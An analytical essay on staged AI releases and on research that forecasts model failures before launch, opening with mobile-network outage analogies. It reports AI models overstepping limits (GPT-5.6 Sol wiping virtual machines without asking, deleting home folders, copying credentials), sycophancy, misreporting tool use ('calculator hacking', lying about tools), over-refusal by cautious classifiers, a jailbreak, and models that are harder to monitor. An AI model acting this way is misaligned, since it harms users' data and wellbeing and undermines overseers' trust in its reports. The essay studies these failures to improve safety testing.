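A mobile network has to know roughly where each phone is to deliver calls, so phones register their location with it from time to time. If the network does not respond, the phone tries again. After an interruption, millions of phones may try to register at once, which engineers call a signalling storm.

KDDI had an outage in Japan six days before the Rogers outage. It began at 1:35 a.m. on 2 July 2022, according to KDDI's *Outline About Communication Failure on July 2, 2022* (2022). Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found that staff working on a core router had misconfigured its routing, which cut off part of the traffic. Phones repeated their registration requests until they overloaded the voice-call exchanges and the subscriber database nationwide. Customers had difficulty making calls and sending text messages, and some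 phones had trouble with data too. KDDI served over 31 million users, and the network had not fully recovered two days later, according to Converge Digest. The outage also affected Rakuten's customers because of Rakuten's agreement with KDDI.

A rough calculation shows how a short interruption can have such a large effect. Suppose 30 million phones each register once an hour, or about 8,300 registrations a second. If registration fails for 15 minutes, 7.5 million phones will have tried and failed. If each of them tries again every minute, they add 125,000 requests a second, 15 times the normal rate. A system built for two or three times its normal load can't answer most of these requests in time, so the phones keep sending them even after engineers have corrected the original mistake.

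The remedy is to let phones back in gradually. If the system in this example can complete 20,000 registrations a second, and the network holds back the other phones without making them retry, the backlog clears in about 11 minutes. Rogers similarly limited how fast phones could register during its recovery, as it had learned to do from an outage in April 2021, and removed the limit only when every region looked healthy. Xona Partners credits this with a smoother recovery.

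An operator can rehearse such a surge, but the ratio of phones to capacity matters more than the size of the test. If 30,000 simulated phones connected to a test system with a thousandth of the real system's capacity, retries would again reach 15 times the normal load. The same 30,000 phones would cause no trouble on a full-size system, and neither would a trial with a few thousand customers. After KDDI's outage, the ministry issued a stern warning and written instructions to prevent another.

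## AI releases on record: what staging caught and what it missed

A new AI model, like a new mobile network, usually reaches the public in stages. The developer's employees use it first. At OpenAI, they write code and run experiments with the model while software monitors it for misbehaviour. Outside testers then pose as attackers and try to get dangerous help from it. Some work for security firms, others for government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Selected customers may then use the model for their own work. At general release anyone can use it, though the developer may still block certain functions or reserve them for trusted customers.

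Developers sometimes limit a release for reasons other than finding faults. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a model that was very good at finding security holes to about 50 organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. In June, OpenAI limited a release at the US government's request. These limits can still reveal faults by accident, but the reason for the limit determines who the first users are. Security engineers who search code for holes, for example, will learn little about how the model talks to somebody in a mental health crisis.

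### Early releases, 2019–2024

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user typed. It worried that people would mass-produce misleading text, so it published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI staged the release by size because it was publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anybody could copy them. Each stage therefore tested a different model. If only the largest wrote well enough to interest a propagandist, releasing the smaller ones would not have shown how it would be misused.

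Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to people on a waiting list in February 2023. In long conversations with them, it could become hostile or declare its love. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the chatbot, and about ten days after the launch it limited each conversation to five questions. Tests that ask one question per conversation can't reveal a fault like this, however many questions they include.

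Google let people opt in to AI-written search answers for a year before it gave "AI Overviews" to all American users in May 2024. Within weeks, people were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Google said practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread. Volunteers in a trial probably ask mostly about things they want to know, but a general release also attracts people who want to make the product look foolish.

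### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest account of a failed release. It describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

To train such an update, OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

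OpenAI then tested the combined model. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally went well. The safety tests that could block a release checked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. Some experienced staff who spent time talking to the model felt that it was slightly off, but they complained about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. Finally, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one, much as a canary comparison does. They seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with their ratings over its testers' unease.

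The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the trial gave the wrong answer

The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. But training had just taught the model to earn more thumbs-up, so a fault like flattery would improve its results in this test.

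A bigger trial would have made things worse. If users approve of 70 percent of the old model's rated answers and 72 percent of the new one's, about 8,400 rated answers from each version are enough to detect the difference, by the standard formula for such comparisons. With a million answers, the company would be more certain that users preferred the new model but still wouldn't know why.

Users also rate an answer moments after reading it, but encouragement to quit a job or confront a relative does its damage later. In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

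Spreading the rollout over a month would probably not have helped if OpenAI had kept watching the same measurements, since the A/B test was already a small first stage. A test for sycophancy could have caught the fault, for example by describing a hundred bad plans to both versions and counting how many each one praised. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, but its release process included no such test. The company began adding one after the rollback.

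This fault was foreseeable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models have a whole section against sycophancy. OpenAI had written the rule but had not measured whether a new version followed it. The company has since promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as grounds for stopping a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early.

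### A small share of a very large number

One of the biggest lessons OpenAI drew was that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, the number would have been about 350,000 people in the spring, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and about 560,000 in October, when it had about 800 million. The estimate counts everyone who shows these signs, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them.

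A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven people in crisis. If an update raised the chance that such a person gets a dangerous answer during the week from 5 to 10 percent, the difference would be undetectable among seven people. After general release, the update would give dangerous answers to another 28,000 people every week. To have a good chance of detecting the change, an A/B test would need some 430,000 users in each group, enough to include about 300 people in crisis. It would also need a way of recognising those people, because their ratings would barely affect the average. Developers can instead test the model directly on conversations of this kind, but only after they have realised that such conversations are common enough to matter.

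### Mythos Preview: a head start for defenders

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but released it only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

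Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the first weeks. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the model estimated that they contained 6,202 high or critical flaws. By 22 May, security firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, including 1,094 that were high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

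The staged release showed that people who could check and repair code were the bottleneck, and that a better model would only lengthen their queue. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have been finding the same flaws while the queue grew.

The head start was short, though. Researchers usually give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public after 63 days, when developers still had almost four weeks left to fix a flaw that a partner had reported on 7 April. Some defenders therefore depended on the new model's safeguards as well as their own repairs.

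### Fable 5: released, withdrawn and released again

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without some of the safeguards against cyberattacks. Claude Fable 5 went to everybody, with separate AI programs called classifiers that check each conversation. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously at first and planned to loosen them later. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

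A week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had announced about 150 new partners and said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June, Anthropic called its safeguards robust enough. It has not explained what changed in those seven days. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready when it wrote the earlier statement, but a reader of that statement would have expected a longer wait.

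Outside testers had searched for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Two months of Glasswing could add little to this evidence, because the partners needed the functions that Fable 5 blocks. Only the testers and some customers with early access had used the model with its classifiers before the public did.

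At first, Fable 5 did not tell users when it gave weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that AI researchers were furious. Anthropic soon changed the policy so that the model tells users when it refuses or hands over such a request. A few dozen AI researchers would very likely have made the same complaint if Anthropic had shown them the policy beforehand.

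On the evening of 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that holding every developer to that standard would stop releases across the industry.

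Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic tried the attack task on eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all could do it. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and reached a similar conclusion. The government has not published its own evidence, so most of what outsiders know comes from the company it acted against. The available evidence suggests that the jailbreak was real but gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

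Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. In September, Anthropic released updated versions meant to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

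The withdrawal shows that a developer can cut off a very large number of people's access to a model within hours if the model runs on the developer's own servers. It also exposed a gap in Anthropic's preparations. A company can return to an earlier stage only if it can identify which users belong in that stage. Anthropic could separate the Glasswing partners from the public but not Americans from foreigners, so a partial restriction ended up applying to everyone.

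### GPT-5.6: a preview for approved customers

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, whose most powerful version is called Sol. At the government's request, the release began with a limited preview. The government approved each of the roughly 20 companies that took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to reporting by The Information cited in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026).

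The legal position was unclear. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which the government could examine a model for up to 30 days before its release. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that, when the general release came, a White House official denied that anyone had cleared it and said that companies alone decide on timing. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the preview a short-term step that should not become the default, because it kept good tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

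OpenAI nevertheless wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Twenty trusted companies can test the second fairly well, because they will complain if the model refuses a reasonable request. They are a poor test of the safeguards against misuse, because the government chose them for being unlikely to misuse the model. To test those safeguards, OpenAI relied on hired attackers and on automated attacks that used more than 700,000 hours of processor time.

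During the 13-day preview, CAISI tested the model and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), but he didn't list them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the preview uncovered a serious fault.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the general release on 9 July, describes how Sol behaved when OpenAI employees used it for programming. Sol rarely took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, but it did so more often than its predecessor. One employee had allowed it to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). When Sol couldn't find them, it picked three others and wiped them without asking, and the employee may have lost work.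 OpenAI released Sol with advice to supervise it during long programming tasks.

Within a week of the release, users were reporting that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), looked into "a handful" of reports. He said the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the HOME setting, which tells programs where a user's own files are, and had then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given the model full access to their computer and switched off the protections that would have contained it. OpenAI called such cases extremely rare and promised extra safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

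eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* sets these reports beside the lost virtual machines, and the comparison is fair up to a point. OpenAI knew that the model could destroy things without permission. It apparently didn't know about the mistake with the home folder, which looks more like carelessness than overreach. Its own test for data loss measured whether the model overwrote a user's changes during a programming task, and there Sol did about as well as its predecessor. With earlier models, OpenAI had also added cautionary instructions to prevent such losses. It had trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them, and nobody outside the company can say whether they would have prevented the deletions.

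The preview was probably too small to find this fault. Suppose the model deletes the home folder in one of every 100,000 sessions with full access, and the 20 companies ran 20,000 such sessions in total. The chance of seeing at least one deletion would be about 18 percent. After general release, a million such sessions a day would produce about ten deletions a day. Companies that the government trusts with a new model are also more likely than hobbyists to keep the protections switched on.

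### Models that may never come out

OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the start of September it announced that Astra had reached the "critical" level and that it would soon release the model widely, but give its most powerful hacking functions only to trusted testers at first. By then both companies had settled on much the same arrangement of releasing a model to everyone while limiting some of its functions to a few users.

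Some models are never released. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for programming and producing data. The model was noticeably better than the company's public models at many internal tasks, but the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental versions it doesn't intend to sell.

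By November this had become a dispute inside both companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Some wanted to keep future models internal, some wanted to stop training them, and others thought the problems were fixable. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

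Anthropic is right about that. Internal use limits how many people have a model, but the harm it can do depends on what those people let it access. A member of the public may ask it to plan a holiday, while an employee may let it run experiments on the company's servers, near its security systems and the next model's training data. Before any customer could use GPT-5.6, it destroyed virtual machines at OpenAI. In another case, it copied login credentials between machines without permission.

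Keeping a model internal also limits what people learn about it. Staff use it mostly for programming and research, so they would not find out how it treats a frightened patient. That doesn't matter while the model stays internal, but a year of internal use would be poor preparation for releasing it later. Outsiders would learn even less, because companies publish their most detailed safety reports when they release a model.

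### Learning from release, and who pays for it

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which it describes in the GPT-5.6 report as "starting conservatively and improving based on what we learn from real-world use". It argued for learning this way in its 2025 account of the GPT-4o failure. The company tests extensively for known severe dangers before a release. But it can't predict every problem, and real use shows what the tests missed and what matters to users when problems are subtle or new, such as a change in tone.

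A good deal of evidence supports this argument. Ordinary users brought to light the problems with long Bing conversations, questions about eating rocks and deleted home folders. Delay also leaves defenders with worse tools, since OpenAI judges GPT-5.6 to be better at finding and repairing security flaws than at exploiting them. GPT-4o supports the argument less than OpenAI suggests, because real use confirmed a warning the company already had from some of its testers.

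Critics object that the company learns while its users bear the risk. The 2025 update went to hundreds of millions of people without an announcement, and none of them had agreed to test it. For most, the harm was a few days of silly compliments. But restoring the old version, as OpenAI did, would not have restored the health of somebody who stopped taking medication because ChatGPT praised the idea. Letting volunteers go first is fairer, but volunteers differ from the public, as Google found. The objection is strongest where a developer could have found the fault more easily another way. It applies fully to sycophancy, which a simple test could have measured, and much less to the mistake with the home folder, which few people would have thought to test for.

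Competition may also shorten the stages. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) argues that executives who fear losing their lead make decisions they would otherwise avoid. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought those companies might release them without safeguards. A developer who believes this has a reason to keep the limited release short, because the head start it gives defenders will end anyway.

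In 2026, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and might otherwise have skipped that stage. A few weeks later, it slowed Astra voluntarily, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public and Anthropic's strongest models were already on the market. Competition therefore doesn't always stop a company from slowing down. But companies can also choose to speed up, and nothing fixes in advance how long a limited release must last or what must happen during it. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), several investors and executives complained about the uncertainty and said they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions about access.

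Staged rollout relies on the developer being able to withdraw a model or repair its safeguards. Developers of open-weight models can do neither once they have published the weights for anyone to download. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that such models are harder to keep safe for this reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Supporters of open models consider it their great strength that no company can decide who uses them or how. Some critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, suspect that companies like Anthropic want safety rules that keep competitors out.

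Both sides can be right, because a company that publishes a model's weights can then neither cut off its customers nor correct a mistake. It can first run the model on its own servers for some months and learn from the users, but once the weights are out it can't stage the release any further or reverse it. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o in about a day, and Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in under three weeks. If the weights had been published, anybody could have kept using the flattering GPT-4o, and an attacker could have run Fable 5 without its classifiers from the start.

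## Experiments that forecast an AI model's behaviour before full release

A developer who could forecast how a model will behave would depend less on being able to withdraw it. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to forecast failures by measuring how close a model comes to failing on a small set of test queries, then extrapolating to a much larger set. Researchers at OpenAI have replayed users' past conversations, with a new model giving the responses, and counted its failures.

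### Near misses

If a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, by the 3/*n* rule. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from such a test by measuring how likely the model was to comply with the requests it refused. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply when the request is repeated. The elicitation probability of a request is the chance that it makes the model produce a given behaviour in a single response. If two refused requests have elicitation probabilities of 5 percent and one in a billion, both count as passes, but the first is a warning because the model would comply with it about once in 20 attempts.

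Researchers can estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer by sending it the same query hundreds of times. Calculating the probability of one specific harmful answer takes less computation, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A single calculation can reveal a one-in-a-billion chance.

The main forecast concerns the worst query, the one with the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. The worst of 100,000 queries is usually worse than the worst of 1,000, just as the highest flood in a century is usually higher than the highest in a decade. Engineers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate a hundred-year flood from a shorter record, and Jones and colleagues apply it to queries.

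### Extending the line

They first convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Let *S*(*Q*) be the share of queries that score above *Q*. Extreme value theory allows three kinds of tail. Jones and colleagues assume the kind named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, in which the logarithm of this share follows a straight line among the highest scores:

ln *S*(*Q*) = *aQ* + *b*

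The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of *n* queries should have roughly the score that one query in *n* exceeds, so they set *S*(*Q*) to 1/*n*:

ln(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

Since ln(1/*n*) equals −ln *n*, this gives

*Q* = −(ln *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*.

The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign before *b*, which must be a mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives it with a plus sign.

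Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 percent. Their scores are −1.93 and −1.53, and the line through these two points has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −15.58. For 100,000 queries, ln *n* is 11.51, so *Q* is −0.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 13 percent. With the sign as printed, the answer would be 99 percent. A shortcut is to multiply −ln *p* by two-thirds for each tenfold increase in queries, which in this example raises the worst query's probability from 0.1 percent to 1, 4.6 and then 13 percent.

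Many queries that each carry a small risk can together make a harmful answer likely. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this total risk as well as the risk from the worst query. They also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

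### How accurate the extrapolation was

For their main experiment, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have been off by a factor in the thousands. Most of these misses would not have changed a decision, because the true and forecast probabilities were both tiny. Using 1,000 test queries instead of 100 reduced the average error from a factor of about 100 to about 20.

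Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the worst query 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

These experiments mostly measured the probability of one exact answer, but a model can phrase the same dangerous instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each query and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In some cases, no test query succeeded more than half the time but a later query did. The method predicted 75 percent of these cases.

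They also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those a company might give a medical or sales assistant, and asked the model two-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast for the worst set of instructions was off by about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to two-choice questions may be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

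The models were Claude 3 and 3.5 versions from 2024, several generations behind those on sale at the end of 2026. The simulated deployments were also at most a few thousand times larger than the tests, while a popular model receives billions of queries. Jones and colleagues think the trend would hold at that scale, but they could not check. Above all, they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real attackers and users change what they ask over time.

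### When the test lacks a kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method can fail even when both sets of queries come from the same source. A small test may contain no example of a rare and especially effective kind of attack. If 0.3 percent of queries are of that kind, a test of 44 queries will probably include none, while 900 later queries will almost certainly include at least one. The line is then fitted only to ordinary queries, and the forecast is too low.

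This also happened with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The finding that the method usually errs by overestimating risk therefore doesn't hold for every set of queries.

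One proposed method changes the model to make its behaviour easier to forecast. During training, researchers repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, use the test to forecast the model's behaviour in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60.

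Training can also make a model more predictable by making it behave worse. In an early version without safeguards, training improved the forecasts but raised the highest chance of leaking the password from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The researchers fixed this by blocking the parts of each adjustment that would raise a risk score. They then sampled more than 8,000 longer replies in a harder version of the game. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the retrained model in none.

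A gentler version of the training cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of only 3.2. The largest model trained in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. The training also needs examples of the rare kind of query, so it can't prepare a model for an attack if nobody has collected examples of it.

### Reaching rare answers with fewer samples

Other researchers try to measure small probabilities with fewer samples instead of extrapolating. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create unsafe versions of a model that give harmful answers often. They sample from these versions and weight each answer by how likely the original model is to give it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth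 of one. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would have a 5 percent chance of containing any harmful answer.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the original model rather than building a second one. They start many responses and regularly shift effort to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end badly, judging by the model's internal activity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers even smaller probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some of the estimates it examines are mostly too high for rare events, because a model's internal activity has more extreme values than the method assumes.

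To use any of these methods, a developer has to know which behaviour to look for. The methods would not have helped OpenAI with sycophancy in 2025, when its release process had no test for it.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can also find behaviour nobody has listed. OpenAI calls the method Deployment Simulation.

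The researchers pick user messages at random from conversations with an older model and keep each one with everything that came before it. They replace the older model's reply with one from the new model. An automated audit then searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. For each kind on the list, they freeze the instructions of an AI grader, measure how often the misbehaviour occurs, and use that rate as the forecast. If the company releases the model, they run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates.

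The test covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying details and left out business customers, conversations with attached files and the coding product Codex. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about what a tool had returned.

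The team made only its GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Registering both sets before seeing the results protects against choosing forecasts to fit the outcome, but only the first set could have informed a decision about whether to release GPT-5.4.

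### Which way the rates moved

A developer mainly wants to know whether a new model will misbehave more or less than the last one. OpenAI previously judged this with "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, replies that helped with violent crime fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000, but unsafe answers to the challenging prompts rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent. The simulation correctly showed a fall.

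Over three launches, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 percent), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54 percent). Three of the six changes that the challenging prompts missed were in the extremism category, where no model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead would be much smaller, at 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

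These figures cover only changes that turned out to be large, and a developer can't know beforehand which those will be. A more useful measure is how often the simulation was right when it predicted a large change. According to the paper's rounded rates, it predicted 12 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 and got the direction right in 10. That is still a good result for a test that needs no specially written prompts.

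### Compared with assuming no change

The forecasts of exact rates were also fairly good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was about 7 or 15.

But the simplest possible forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this on 11 of the 20 categories and had a slightly worse average score. Neither the March forecasts nor the April ones showed a significant advantage. Williams and colleagues give examples of both successes and failures, with rates per 100,000 replies:

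| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The scoring rule gives common behaviours the most weight, so the error on made-up facts cancelled out the success on lying about tools. The simulation beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. The researchers point to the first result, but it is a weak defence because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories that changed a lot.

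The true rate for emotional dependence was three times the forecast. This error matters because emotional dependence is one of the two tracked categories closest to the harm that the sycophantic GPT-4o could do.

### The miss on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for something. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit found it when the researchers later simulated that launch, so a simulation at the time would probably have revealed it before release. It was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during these launches, so the audit has had only one such success, and the fault it found was fairly common.

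For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of calculator hacking was 21 times too low. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, as a first approximation of the number of failures. By this method, a billion replies would include 17,000 cases of calculator hacking at the forecast rate and 352,000 at the true rate.

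To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have produced the same rates as real use, but the rates differed, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Changes in what users asked mattered less, since without the mismatch the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main problem was software that produced replies differently from the live service, and has since fixed that software. Forecasts for later models will show whether the fix was enough.

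### Whether the model can tell

A forecast is more credible if the model can't distinguish the test from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was real or a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment. They also looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how its overseers will judge it.

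| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% in alignment tests, none found in ability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% in alignment tests, 0.8–29% in ability tests |

The model recognised most of the traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called "solution.py", which are rare in ordinary conversation. Many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from users who were testing its abilities or pasting in homework.

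These results are strong evidence that GPT-5.2 could not easily tell replayed conversations from real ones. But the second and third measures depend on the model writing down its suspicions, which a later model might not do. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The graders for misaligned behaviour also read the model's reasoning, so a model that is harder to monitor could look better behaved than it is.

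### Simulating the tools

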